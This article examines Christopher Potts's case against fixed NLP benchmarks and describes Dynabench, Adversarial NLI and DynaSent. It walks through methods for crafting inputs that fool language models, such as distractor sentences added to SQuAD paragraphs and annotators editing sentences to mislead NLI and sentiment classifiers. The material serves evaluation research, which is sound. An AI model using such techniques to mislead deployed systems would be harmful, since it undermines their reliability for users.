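# Christopher Potts on Dynabench, DynaSent and the limits of fixed language benchmarks

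## Why Potts argues that fixed benchmarks overstate what models can do

Christopher Potts is a professor of linguistics and, by courtesy, of computer science at Stanford University. Potts works partly on benchmarks, the shared test sets that researchers use to score and compare systems in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems for human language. In talks and joint papers from 2021, Potts argued that the usual kind of benchmark, collected once and then left unchanged, overstates what language models can do. The proposed remedy was Dynabench, a platform on which people write new test examples against a live model.

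The criticism covers some of Potts's own work. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Potts, 2025) lists him as a co-author of the papers that introduced three widely used tests. Two of them, the IMDB film reviews (2011) and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (2013), test whether a system can tell praise from complaint. The third is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI (2015).

### How a fixed benchmark works

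One example is SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts, or is neutral towards a second sentence, the hypothesis. "A turtle danced" entails "A turtle moved". Potts explains in the course slides *Natural Language Inference* that the makers of SNLI used photo captions as premises and paid crowdworkers to write the hypotheses. The dataset has 550,152 pairs for training and about 10,000 each for development and the final test.

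In *Analysis methods in NLP*, Potts breaks a standard evaluation into five steps. Researchers create a dataset by a single process. They split it into training and test parts and set the test part aside. They build their system on the training part. They measure accuracy on the test part only after all development is over, and they report the result as an estimate of how well the system will generalize. Benchmark makers usually add a public leaderboard and an estimate of human performance, which they get by giving people the same questions.

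The weakness is that a single process produces both the training and test data. If crowdworkers have habits, those habits appear in both, and a system can exploit them without doing the task. Researchers call such an accidental pattern an artifact. SNLI has strong artifacts. A model that sees the hypothesis without the premise should do no better than chance, which is 33%, but Potts reports in another *Natural Language Inference* handout that such models typically reach 65–70%. He credits the observation to Leonid Keselman, who made it in a 2016 project for Potts's course. A model can therefore get a good share of SNLI answers right without doing any inference.

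### Saturation

A benchmark saturates when systems score so high on it, often above the human estimate, that it no longer distinguishes between them. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which has 19 authors including Potts, plots the histories of several benchmarks on one chart, including MNIST (handwritten digits), Switchboard (telephone speech), ImageNet (photographs) and newer language tests. To make the curves comparable, the chart sets the first published score on each benchmark at −1 and the human level at 0. A system's score *s* is plotted as (*s* − *h*) / (*h* − *s₀*), where *s₀* is the first score and *h* is the human score. If the first system scored 50 and people score 90, a later score of 80 would appear at −0.25, three quarters of the way from the first score to the human level.

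The older curves take many years to reach zero, and the newer ones take only a few. The chart measures how fast models reach the zero line, which is only as accurate as each benchmark's estimate of human performance.

GLUE is the starkest case. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built the benchmark from a range of existing language-understanding tasks. They included tasks with little training data to favour models that carry general knowledge of language from one task to another. They described solving GLUE as "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods", which train a model on one task and reuse it on others. GLUE saturated within a year. By the time Kiela and colleagues wrote, models also ranked above humans on the leaderboard of its harder successor, SuperGLUE.

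Kiela and colleagues argued that the models of 2021 had saturated benchmarks without acquiring the abilities those benchmarks were meant to measure. Their evidence was that systems with excellent scores failed on simple examples elsewhere. Potts gave examples of such failures in his 2021 talks.

### One added sentence

Potts presented his main evidence in *Towards more meaningful benchmarks for natural language understanding*, a talk at Carnegie Mellon University on April 2, 2021. The evidence is an experiment from Jia and Liang's 2017 paper, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. The experiment used SQuAD, a benchmark of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. SQuAD's F1 score measures how much a system's answer overlaps with the right one, on a scale up to 100.

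One SQuAD paragraph concerns Peyton Manning, who at 39 became the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl. The previous record holder was John Elway, who had won Super Bowl XXXIII with the Broncos at 38. The question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and a system called BiDAF Ensemble correctly returned John Elway. Jia and Liang then added a sentence at the end: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." It concerns a different man, a different number and a different game, so the right answer stays the same. The system now returned Jeff Dean. (On Potts's slides the intruder is Leland Stanford.)

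To make such sentences in bulk, Jia and Liang used a program to alter the question. It replaced nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones, so that a question about ABC's domestic television distribution became one about NBC's foreign distribution. The program then picked a made-up answer of the right type from a list and combined it with the altered question to form a statement. Five crowdworkers separately corrected the grammar, and three others discarded versions that were still ungrammatical or conflicted with the true answer. Jia and Liang then kept the remaining sentence that produced the model's worst answer.

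Jia and Liang tried this on 1,000 SQuAD questions with sixteen published systems. Average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The table lists seven of the systems, with Jia and Liang's scores and the ranks Potts derived from them. E marks an ensemble of several trained copies, and S marks a single copy.

| System | Original F1 | F1 with added sentence | Original rank | Rank with added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
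| ReasoNet-E | 81.1 | 39.4 | 1 | 5 |
| SEDT-E | 80.1 | 35.0 | 2 | 10 |
| BiDAF-E | 80.0 | 34.2 | 3 | 12 |
| Mnemonic-E | 79.1 | 46.2 | 4 | 2 |
| Mnemonic-S | 78.5 | 46.6 | 7 | 1 |
| Match-S | 71.4 | 27.3 | 14 | 15 |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 23.2 | 16 | 16 |

People's scores fell too, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop comes from taking the worst result over up to five versions of a question. With five tries, somebody is likely to make a mistake. When Jia and Liang instead attached one approved sentence at random, people scored 89.2, only 3.4 points below their original result, while ReasoNet-E scored 49.8 and Mnemonic-S 56.0. Picking the worst case thus accounts for about ten points of each system's fall, and a random distractor still lowered their scores by more than twenty.

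Jia and Liang examined four of the systems and found that in 96.6% of the failures, the wrong answer came from the added sentence. BiDAF Ensemble did better when the question repeated the paragraph's wording. The question shared a four-word string with the original paragraph in 41.5% of its successes, compared with 21.0% of its failures. Both findings are consistent with a system that finds the sentence most like the question and takes an answer from it.

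Potts emphasizes the change in ranking as much as the drop in scores. In Stanford's *Behavioral Evaluation of NLU Models, Pt 5* (2023), a recorded lecture from Potts's course, Potts described the original order as "essentially totally shuffled" and saw no evident correlation between the two sets of scores. This slightly overstates the change, because the rank correlation across all sixteen systems is about 0.45, where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical order. But much of that agreement comes from weak systems that stayed near the bottom. The original order was a poor guide to the new order among the top systems, which are the ones a leaderboard is supposed to help people choose between.

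Retraining helped less than it first seemed to. Jia and Liang trained a fresh copy of BiDAF on paragraphs with distractor sentences, and its score on the altered questions rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and drew the made-up answers from a new list, with Charles Babbage in place of Jeff Dean. The retrained system scored 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers used in training.

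All of these systems date from 2017 or earlier. Potts said in the 2023 lecture that he knew of no systematic test of Jia and Liang's examples on more modern models, which use an architecture called the transformer.

### An adversarial test that a later model passed

The CMU talk also includes a contrary result. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, built a new NLI test by changing words in SNLI examples. One premise describes a little girl kneeling in the dirt crying, which entails that the girl is very sad. The entailment still holds if "sad" is changed to "unhappy", but good systems of the time tended to call the new pair a contradiction. Potts's explanation is that they had learned to treat any negation as a sign of contradiction. In another example, a couple enjoy wine, and the hypothesis changes from a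 couple drinking wine to a couple drinking champagne. The correct label changes from entailment to neutral, but systems tended to keep predicting entailment.

A system called Decomposable Attention, trained on SNLI, scored 84.7% on the original test and 51.9% on the new one. ESIM, another leading system, fell from 87.9% to 65.6%. KIM, a version of ESIM with access to WordNet, a database of relations between words, lost only 5.1 points. Potts discounts KIM's result because Glockner and colleagues had used WordNet to create the test. Still, the result suggests that the other systems lacked knowledge of particular words more than general skill at inference.

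Potts then ran a newer model, RoBERTa, on the same set. RoBERTa is a transformer that its developers first trained on a large body of general text. Potts downloaded a copy with further training on MultiNLI, a more varied relative of SNLI, and used it without adjustments. Its accuracy was 97%, according to his slide, even though its NLI training came from a different dataset than the test examples. In the Stanford lecture, Potts called the adversary essentially solved and thought even cynics would count this as progress.

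Extra data is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. When Glockner and colleagues added MultiNLI to ESIM's training, its accuracy on the new test rose from 65.6% to 74.9%, far short of the newer model's 97%. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from the newer model itself and its general training. Potts set aside the neutral pairs as too few to judge, so the result doesn't show how well the model handles cases like the wine and the champagne.

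This partly weakens the case against fixed benchmarks, because some of the weaknesses that adversarial tests expose are temporary. A critic who cites an old failure may be describing a problem that newer models no longer have. But it also supports the case, because a challenge set is itself a fixed test, and this one stopped being challenging within three years. Kiela and colleagues regard challenge sets as useful but insufficient, adding that many are too small for reliable comparisons and that models' results on them can be unstable.

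### From a score to an ability

Potts argues that a benchmark score is a poor proxy for the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Systems that score high, sometimes above the human estimate, fail on simple variants of the task that people handle easily. Kiela and colleagues conclude that standard evaluation methods "overstate the ability of our models".

The SQuAD evidence supports this argument a little less neatly than the talks imply. When Jia and Liang ran their experiment, the best SQuAD system scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2. By 2023 the top 30 entries on the SQuAD leaderboard were at or above human level, but these were newer systems, and Potts had no adversarial results for them. The experiment therefore shows that systems with high scores could be brittle, but none of those systems had beaten people on SQuAD.

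Potts argues that a high benchmark score doesn't prove a model has the ability being tested. In *Behavioral Eval of NLU Models, Pt 2* (2023), another lecture from the Stanford course, he illustrates this with a program that labels number words even or odd. It labels four, 21, 32, 36 and 63 correctly. But the program is a lookup table with only those five entries, and it answers "odd" for everything else, so it gets 22 wrong. No run of correct answers could have ruled this out, because a test covers only the cases its creators thought of.

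It is just as risky to conclude from a failure that a model lacks an ability. Potts asks whether the model has seen enough data to support the generalization that a test requires. Someone who hears 3, 5, 7 may continue with 9 (odd numbers) or 11 (primes), and it would be unfair to mark either wrong. The same problem arises in a real test of negation. After training on SNLI, BERT, an earlier transformer, had close to zero accuracy on pairs where a "not" reverses the entailment. Negation is rare in such training data, so the result alone cannot show that BERT is unable to learn it.

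Potts teaches a method that Liu, Schwartz and Smith proposed in 2019 for investigating whether a model fails a challenge because of its training data or because of a limit in the model itself. They train the failing model on a small number of challenge examples and test it again. If it recovers while keeping its original score, the training data had a gap, but if it doesn't recover, the fault may lie in the model. On one NLI challenge set built around negation, 100 examples closed more than 90% of ESIM's performance gap. On another, built around spelling errors, extra examples made little difference. On Jia and Liang's SQuAD test, the extra training closed about 60% of the performance gap, but the systems got worse on ordinary SQuAD questions. Potts thinks that a failed challenge more often reveals a gap in the data than a limit of the model, and warns that researchers have an incentive to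 announce that they have found a limit of the model.

Neither a high benchmark score nor a failure on a variant settles whether a model has the ability being tested. After the SQuAD experiment, ReasoNet-E's original score of 81.1 was still a fair forecast of how it would do on more questions like SQuAD's, but the score overstates what the model can do if it is taken as a measure of reading in general.

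### What fixed tests still offer

Potts discussed how benchmark scores become broader claims about ability in *Reliable characterizations of NLP systems as a social responsibility*, a keynote at the 2021 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. A newspaper had reported that robots were better at reading than humans. An NLP researcher would take this to mean that a model had passed the field's estimate of human performance on SQuAD, while an executive might ask whether the company could now automate its question answering. All three were responding to the same score. Potts's first rule for the field is to state accurately what a dataset or system does and does not do.

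The keynote also sets fixed datasets against dynamic ones, which gain new rounds of examples as models improve.

| | Benefits | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Ease of measurement; efficiency | Community-wide overfitting; inevitable deficiencies |
| Dynamic | Diversity; goals that can evolve | Expense; harder comparisons |

Overfitting here means that a whole research community adapts its systems to the peculiarities of one test over years of work on it. Potts cites Strathern's Law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. As some support for this, he pointed out in the 2023 lecture that published scores on SNLI had climbed almost without interruption, which suggests that researchers were learning from one another how to do well on SNLI in particular.

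Potts's own course slides include evidence on the other side. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and tried to copy the original collection process. Accuracy fell on both, but the new scores had a close linear relationship with the old ones, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. Despite heavy reuse, the original benchmarks were still useful for ranking systems, at least on data of the same kind. Results from image tests can't show whether the same is true of SNLI or SQuAD, but they make overfitting a weaker objection than the artifacts and gaps that a dataset has from the start.

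Potts calls such deficiencies inevitable, and he notes on another slide in the keynote that researchers now find them sooner after a dataset appears. Unlike a fixed test, a dynamic one can change in response to what they find, but its makers have to keep paying people to write and check examples, and scores from different rounds are not directly comparable. To find out whether this year's system beats last year's, a team still has to give both the same questions.

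## How Dynabench collects examples that fool a model, and the objections to it

Facebook's AI laboratory, now Meta AI, built the Dynabench website and opened it in September 2020 with four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Kiela and 18 colleagues, including Potts, jointly made the case for it the next year. Potts's part was the sentiment task. The acknowledgements list grants to Potts from Facebook, Google and a Stanford institute.

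### One round, step by step

The NLI task is the best example of the procedure. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had already run three rounds of it for *Adversarial NLI*, and Dynabench started from those rounds.

Each round has a target model, usually one of the strongest available. An annotator receives a short passage and a label, and has to write a sentence that fits the label but that the model will misclassify. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The label was entailment, and the annotator wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, which the model classified as neutral.

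Annotators see the model's probability for each label as soon as they submit a sentence. If the model is right, they try again with the same passage, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones. If it is wrong, they explain why they think it failed. Two other people then check the example, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree. The organizers drop examples if the writer and the checkers still disagree, and pay a bonus for each error that the checkers confirm.

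Confirmed errors make up the round's development and test sets, while the training set also includes attempts that the model got right. Nie and colleagues kept some annotators' work out of the training data so that a model could not benefit from learning those people's habits. They then trained a stronger model on the new data and older datasets, and used it as the next target. According to Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), a new round on Dynabench can start when newer models correctly handle most or all of the examples that fooled earlier ones.

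### Why look for the worst case

An ordinary test set measures how well a model does on average. Kiela and colleagues call the average case "much less interesting" than the worst case, because a model in a critical system has to handle whatever people type into it. Meta AI compares Dynabench's method to an oral exam, where a student who has only memorized facts will struggle with unexpected questions.

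The argument is strongest for a task like hate speech detection, where some users try to get past the system. It is weaker where nobody is trying to trick the model, because the error rate under attack doesn't measure how often the model will fail in ordinary use. Kiela and colleagues accept that a full evaluation needs both adversarial and ordinary data. They also note that the platform could reward other kinds of examples, such as those a model gets right but is very unsure about.

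### The validated model error rate

Dynabench's main measure is the validated model error rate, the number of model errors that other people confirm divided by all the examples collected. If annotators write 100 examples, the model misses 45 and the checkers confirm 35 of those errors, the rate is 35%. Kiela and colleagues reported these figures in 2021:

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Validated model error rate |
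|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech detection | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

The Dynabench paper took the high rates at which annotators fooled the models as proof that NLP was far from solved, but cautioned against comparing tasks, because their interfaces and target models differed. The annotators differed too, since the hate speech project hired and trained its own analysts while the NLI project used crowdworkers. The definition of an error also varied. A question-answering model counted as fooled when its answer overlapped too little with the annotator's, based on a threshold the organizers set. The 43.90% rate for hate speech therefore doesn't show that it was the hardest of the four tasks.

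The 33.24% error rate for NLI is also hard to reconcile with an earlier result. Adversarial NLI's 169,265 examples would make up nearly all of the 170,294 in the table, yet Nie and colleagues reported a verified error rate of only 9.52% for them. The fourth round was far too small to raise that to 33.24%. Kiela and colleagues don't explain the gap, and elsewhere in the same paper they say the rate in the later rounds was below one in ten. The two figures presumably count examples differently, so the 33.24% should be read with caution even on its own.

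### Adversarial NLI from 2019 to 2026

Nie and colleagues used a stronger target model in each round. The last column of the table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on each round's test set after training on all three rounds and older NLI data, where guessing would score 33%.

| Round | Target model | Passages | Verified error rate | Average tries per passage | RoBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
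| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 18.33% | 3.4 | 73.8% |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | Wikipedia | 8.07% | 6.4 | 48.9% |
| 3 | Several stronger RoBERTa models | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, instructions | 8.60% | 6.4 | 44.4% |

Annotators needed nearly twice as many tries after the first round, which suggests that the models had become harder to fool. The slight rise in errors in round 3 probably comes from the new kinds of text, since the error rate on Wikipedia passages alone fell to 6.92%.

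In 2021 Kiela and colleagues wrote that the best models, which scored above 90% on SNLI and MultiNLI, could not exceed 50% on rounds 2 and 3. This was nearly right, though Nie and colleagues had recorded 50.7% on round 2 for a model called XLNet. GPT-3, which was given only a few examples of the task, scored barely above chance.

Scores have since risen a good deal. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports the average accuracy of eight large language models over the three rounds. Grok 4.7 scored 77.9% on a subset of the questions, Qwen3.8-27B 75.2%, GPT-4o 71.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 57.7%. The RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues released scored 56.1%. Only Grok reasoned before answering, and the eight did not include the leading models of late 2026 from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so 77.9% is unlikely to be the limit.

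The same experiments support the claim that adversarial collection reduces artifacts. A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis reached 54.3% on MultiNLI but 42–43% on the rounds of Adversarial NLI. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also deleted every noun from the questions, the seven language models that answered directly kept 36–70% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI but only 14–29% on Adversarial NLI. This means much of MultiNLI can be solved without words that a human reader would need.

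But a low score on Adversarial NLI doesn't mean that a model is poor at inference in general. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had new NLI examples written without the usual giveaways, and didn't select them for fooling a model. All eight models scored between 93% and 98%. These examples were probably easier than average, because the researchers kept only those whose human labels agreed. Still, the gap between the two results shows that scores depend heavily on whether a test is made up of typical cases or the worst ones.

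### Unnatural examples and fixated annotators

People who set out to trick a model may write things that nobody would otherwise say. Kiela and colleagues call this "a real risk", but they argue that crowdsourced text is somewhat artificial anyway. They add that workers can start from real sentences, as in the sentiment task, and that researchers should combine adversarial data with ordinary data. In an earlier question-answering study they cite, training on adversarial data alone hurt performance on ordinary questions, but training on both kinds of data did not.

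Annotators may also find one weakness and keep exploiting it, so that the next model corrects it but gets worse at something else. To guard against this, Kiela and colleagues recommend scoring models on every round and on good fixed tests, and having annotators try to fool several different models. They expected that, in the long run, annotators would expose every bias and it would then be fixed.

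Two of the 19 authors soon tested the value of adversarial training data more rigorously. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, the second tried to fool another model, ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model present. All three worked from the same Wikipedia passages for the same base pay, and the first two could earn an extra 15 cents for each question that fooled the model. The study involved 984 workers, took seven months and cost about $50,000.

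Kaushik and colleagues then trained models on equal amounts of each kind of data. Adversarial data helped on other adversarial tests. A RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled BERT scored 6 to 9 points higher on exact match on three such tests than one trained on ordinary questions. But on outside datasets, BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 when trained on ordinary questions, and by more than 10 points on 6 of them.

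Training only on the successful attacks lowered accuracy further. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, BERT gave exact answers to 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled it, 30.3% after training on a random sample of questions from workers trying to fool it, and 35.1% after training on ordinary questions. Mixing adversarial questions with existing data narrowed the gap on many datasets, which fits the advice to combine the two.

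The study also found some of the fixation that critics feared. In one comparison, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", but only 50 of the questions that fooled BERT did. The workers had apparently noticed that BERT was good with dates and moved on to subjects such as arithmetic. This made sense because they earned a bonus for each error, but it leaves a dataset with little coverage of what the model already does well.

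### Whether more rounds help

Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round, but Dynabench's expected benefits come from repeated rounds. Wallace, Williams and colleagues, again including Kiela, therefore ran 20 in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021). To make this feasible, they used only ten passages from old books and two labels, entailed or not entailed. They compared three ways of collecting sentences: with no model, with one fixed target model, and with a target model retrained after every round. Each method produced 11,000 sentences before checking. The test set was a separate collection of about 1,000 examples that NLI researchers had written without a model present.

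Ordinary data gave the best results over the first four rounds, but those results then levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on adversarial examples collected against a changing target made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. It reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues still judged them better value.

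Twenty rounds improved performance on the ten passages, but there was no sign of better inference in general. On two outside NLI tests, models trained by all three methods did about as well as the model they had started from. Wallace and colleagues hoped that the same process with many more passages would have broader effects, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) studied the question mathematically in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. In their main model, each round produces a classifier that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of that round's data. Annotators then find all the cases it gets wrong, and the next round's data mixes these cases with the original data and the errors from earlier rounds. The final prediction for each case is the classifiers' majority vote.

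If training were perfect (ε = 0), three rounds would be enough. No classifier would repeat an earlier one's mistake, so at most one of the three could be wrong about any case and the other two would outvote it. With imperfect training, three rounds still reduce the error from around ε to around ε², for example from 10% to 1%, provided that the original data are close enough to the full range of cases. More rounds are not guaranteed to reduce it much further. Shirali and colleagues prove that however long the process runs, it can end with an error of at least ε²/8, because later classifiers may forget what earlier ones had learned.

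Bad labels do more damage. If a share of cases larger than ε has random labels, no model can learn those cases, so they keep turning up as errors and come to fill a substantial part of the data. Shirali and colleagues also describe a more elaborate design, in which three sequences of three rounds feed into one another. It reduces the error to around ε³ but takes nine rounds of collection.

They checked the result by simulating the simpler process 100 times on CIFAR-10 images and 50 times on SNLI. They kept only examples that an initial model had labelled correctly, so a perfect score was possible. On average, the error still levelled off above zero on both datasets.

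The proof doesn't conflict with the gains that Wallace and colleagues saw after round four, because it concerns the worst case and a lucky sequence may do much better. But it undermines the expectation that annotators will eventually get every bias fixed, particularly since Shirali and colleagues assumed annotators who never miss an error.

### Comparing models on examples that fooled another model

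Other objections concern Dynabench as a test. One is that examples collected to fool today's models may be unfair to future ones. Kiela and colleagues admit that they can't fully account for future models, but they assume that several current models with different designs are a reasonable stand-in if they are already fairly good at the task. Adversarial NLI offers some support for this assumption. Its examples fooled BERT and RoBERTa models in 2019, and seven of the eight language models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested in 2026 still scored lower on it than on MultiNLI.

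Bowman (the first author of SNLI) and Dahl agree in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that existing benchmarks are broken, but argue that collecting a model's failures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of cases, but on different ones. On a test made from the first model's errors, the first model scores zero and the second gets a perfect score, though they are equally good. Researchers then have an incentive to build models that are different without being better. Such a test also leaves out skills that the target model has already mastered, so it can't detect when a new model lacks them.

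The results of Nie and colleagues contain a mild case of this. After the same training on SNLI and MultiNLI, RoBERTa beat BERT on the ordinary tests for SNLI (92.6% to 91.3%) and MultiNLI (90.8% to 86.7%). But BERT scored higher on the rounds of Adversarial NLI where the targets were RoBERTa models, by 28.9% to 25.4% on round 2 and 28.8% to 22.1% on round 3. All four Adversarial NLI scores are below chance, so the reversal is weak evidence about which model is better at inference. Kiela and colleagues thought the choice of target was not yet a big problem, because results on Adversarial NLI did not differ dramatically between models.

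Bowman and Dahl would rather repair fixed tests, with better coverage, more reliable labels, more or harder examples, and penalties for social bias. This is also expensive, because by their estimate detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as much data as detecting one from 80% to 81%. They still see a place for adversarial competitions, in which people attack several systems and compare how hard each is to fool. This would avoid building a test from one model's errors.

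Kiela and colleagues think the main obstacle to adoption is that scores are hard to compare across rounds. They point to machine translation, where organizers issue a new test set every year and researchers accept that a score from 2016 isn't comparable to one from 2014. Rescoring older models on new rounds would also help, and the platform's makers planned to automate this.

### Generated text, cost and saturation

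Dynabench began with tasks where the answer is a label or a stretch of a given text, so it is fairly easy to tell whether the model was wrong. For tasks that call for free text, which has no single right answer, Kiela and colleagues suggest using multiple choice or asking the annotator whether the output is good enough. They leave the rest to further research. This limitation matters more now that people mostly use language models to write.

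They concede that the method is expensive. The makers of each dataset told them that a validated example cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MultiNLI and $1.00 for Adversarial NLI. The price is likely to rise as models improve, since more attempts to fool them will fail. They answer that a harder dataset may last longer. Adversarial NLI has easily outlasted GLUE, and the eight models in the 2026 test still scored between 51% and 78% on it, seven years after its first version. But researchers now use its three rounds as a fixed test, so its difficult examples explain its long life more than continual renewal does.

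Meta AI's launch announcement stated that "The process cannot saturate", and in May 2021 Facebook AI's *Dynaboard* still described benchmarks that "won't saturate". Kiela and colleagues claim only that Dynabench "anticipates dataset saturation", meaning that its organizers expect each round to saturate and plan to start another. This claim is easier to defend, because a new round helps only while people can still find errors that other people recognize as errors. In the 20-round experiment by Wallace and colleagues, attempts to fool the retrained model succeeded less and less often.

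### Who runs Dynabench now

Facebook no longer runs Dynabench. MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for testing computer hardware, took over the platform's development. By then Dynabench had more than 1,800 registered users, who had contributed over 500,000 examples. MLCommons also wanted it to host DataPerf, a series of contests about the quality of datasets and of methods for working with them. Dynabench and DataPerf later came under one MLCommons working group, whose three chairs included Max Bartolo, one of the Dynabench paper's 19 authors.

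In mid-2025 the group's web page, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, listed plans to support the existing tasks, add three new ones a year and adapt the platform to experiments with large language models. It also listed sustainable funding as a goal. It is unclear whether Dynabench is still collecting new rounds of adversarial examples in 2026.

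## DynaSent, a sentiment test built to defeat its own models

Potts's part of Dynabench, the sentiment task, produced DynaSent, a dataset of 121,634 English sentences labelled positive, negative or neutral. In *DynaSent* (2021), Potts, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and Douwe Kiela describe two rounds of collection and promise more once models have improved enough. Potts and Wu contributed equally.

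### Why they chose sentiment

Sentiment analysis was an early success for NLP in research and business, and by 2020 models had excellent scores on its benchmarks. Kiela and colleagues wrote that some people treated the task as solved, with "ethically problematic repercussions". Potts and colleagues deliberately kept the task simple to show that even basic sentiment was still hard.

Potts, Wu and colleagues added the neutral label because a system with only two labels has to classify every text as positive or negative. The preprint of *DynaSent* (2020) reproduces the workers' instructions in full, and one example there is a sentence stating that a book is 972 pages long, which is neither.

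### Round 1: likely errors in real reviews

Potts and colleagues started with Model 0, a RoBERTa classifier trained on about 3.8 million labelled texts from five sources: a small set of customer reviews, the IMDB film reviews, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and reviews from Yelp and Amazon. They counted Yelp and Amazon reviews with one or two stars as negative, three as neutral, and four or five as positive.

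They then used Model 0 to search a collection of 8,021,122 Yelp reviews for sentences it probably got wrong. Half of the sentences they took were ones Model 0 called positive despite coming from a one-star review, or negative despite coming from a five-star review. People had to check the sentences because this mismatch is only a hint of an error. An angry customer may still praise the dessert.

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, received 25 cents for labelling ten sentences. They could choose positive, negative, no sentiment or mixed. Potts and colleagues dropped workers who disagreed with the majority more than 80% of the time and had other people relabel their sentences. Over both rounds they collected 808,289 responses and kept 608,170, five per sentence. They acknowledge that some of the workers they dropped may simply have read the sentences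 differently.

A sentence got a label if at least three of its five workers agreed on it. For 47% of the Round 1 sentences, that label was positive, negative or neutral and differed from Model 0's prediction. For example, Model 0 classified "With Alex, I never got that feeling" as positive, but four of the five workers saw no sentiment in it. The search favoured sentences that Model 0 was likely to get wrong, so the 47% isn't its error rate on Yelp in general.

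### Round 2: workers against Model 1

Potts and colleagues trained a second classifier, Model 1, on a mixture that weighted the Round 1 data about as heavily as all the older data combined. They used all five responses to each sentence, so a sentence that three workers labeled neutral and two labeled positive appeared three times as neutral and twice as positive. This worked slightly better than using only the majority label, which suggests that the disagreements carried some information.

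Model 1 then became the target model on Dynabench. In the prompt condition, the main version of the task, a worker received a real sentence from a Yelp review and could edit it to fool the model. The instructions give the example of "The team did a great job", which a worker aiming for a negative sentence might turn into "The host did a great job of making me feel unwanted."

Workers had ten attempts to fool the model and earned 30 cents whether or not they succeeded. They earned another 30 cents if they succeeded and five people confirmed it in the separate check. To take part, they had to live in the United States, have a good record on at least 1,000 earlier tasks and pass a short quiz on the instructions.

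The success rate was about 19%. Potts and colleagues offer three reasons why it was so much lower than the 47% in Round 1:

- Model 1 was hard to fool. Many workers used up all their attempts, and the failed ones stayed in the dataset.
- Some workers misunderstood the goal and entered sentences that the model handled correctly.
- Many workers wrote sentences with mixed sentiment, such as "I cook my caribbean food and it was okay". The people checking them often chose "mixed", a label that Model 1 could not give.

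The two rates also measure different things, so the drop from 47% to 19% can't show how much better Model 1 was than Model 0. The Round 1 rate is the share of model errors among sentences chosen partly by a search for likely errors, while the Round 2 rate is the share of people's attempts that fooled the model.

### Two error rates for the same sentences

Kiela and colleagues reported a much higher validated model error rate for the sentiment task, 35.00% of 19,975 examples. Round 2 of DynaSent has the same total, with 18,535 sentences for training and 720 each for development and testing, so the two papers appear to describe the same data. The Dynabench paper also lists three rounds for sentiment, while DynaSent has two, only one of which used the platform.

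Potts, Wu, Geiger and Kiela co-wrote both papers, but neither paper explains the difference. One possible cause is the 3,334 mixed sentences, 16.7% of the total, all of which Model 1 was bound to get wrong. Adding that 16.7% to the 19% gives roughly 36%, close to the published 35%, but this is only a guess. The 19% figure comes with a fuller account of the data, and Potts also uses it in his course slides, *Supervised sentiment analysis*.

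### How the test sets produce a score of one third

Potts and colleagues selected the development and test sentences so that the target model would do no better than chance. The Round 1 test set has 1,200 sentences in each class. The simplest way to get the published scores is for Model 0 to have labelled 400 sentences in each class positive, 400 negative and 400 neutral.

Precision is the share of the model's positive predictions that are right, and recall is the share of positive sentences it finds. Both are 400/1,200, or one third. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is also one third. The other two classes have the same F1, so the macro average, the mean of the three F1 scores, is 33.3. In Round 2, with 240 sentences per class, each cell would hold 80.

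At least four of the five workers also had to agree on each sentence's label. In Round 1, the original review's star rating could not help predict that label. In Round 2, every test sentence had to come from a different prompt.

Model 1, the target model, scores 33.3 on the Round 2 test set because of how the test sentences were selected. Workers fooled it with about 19% of their sentences, but its errors make up two thirds of the test set. This design is still milder than Adversarial NLI's, where the test sets contain only confirmed errors. Model 1 got the other third of DynaSent's test sentences right, so a new model can also lose points by failing at something Model 1 could do.

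### The human estimate

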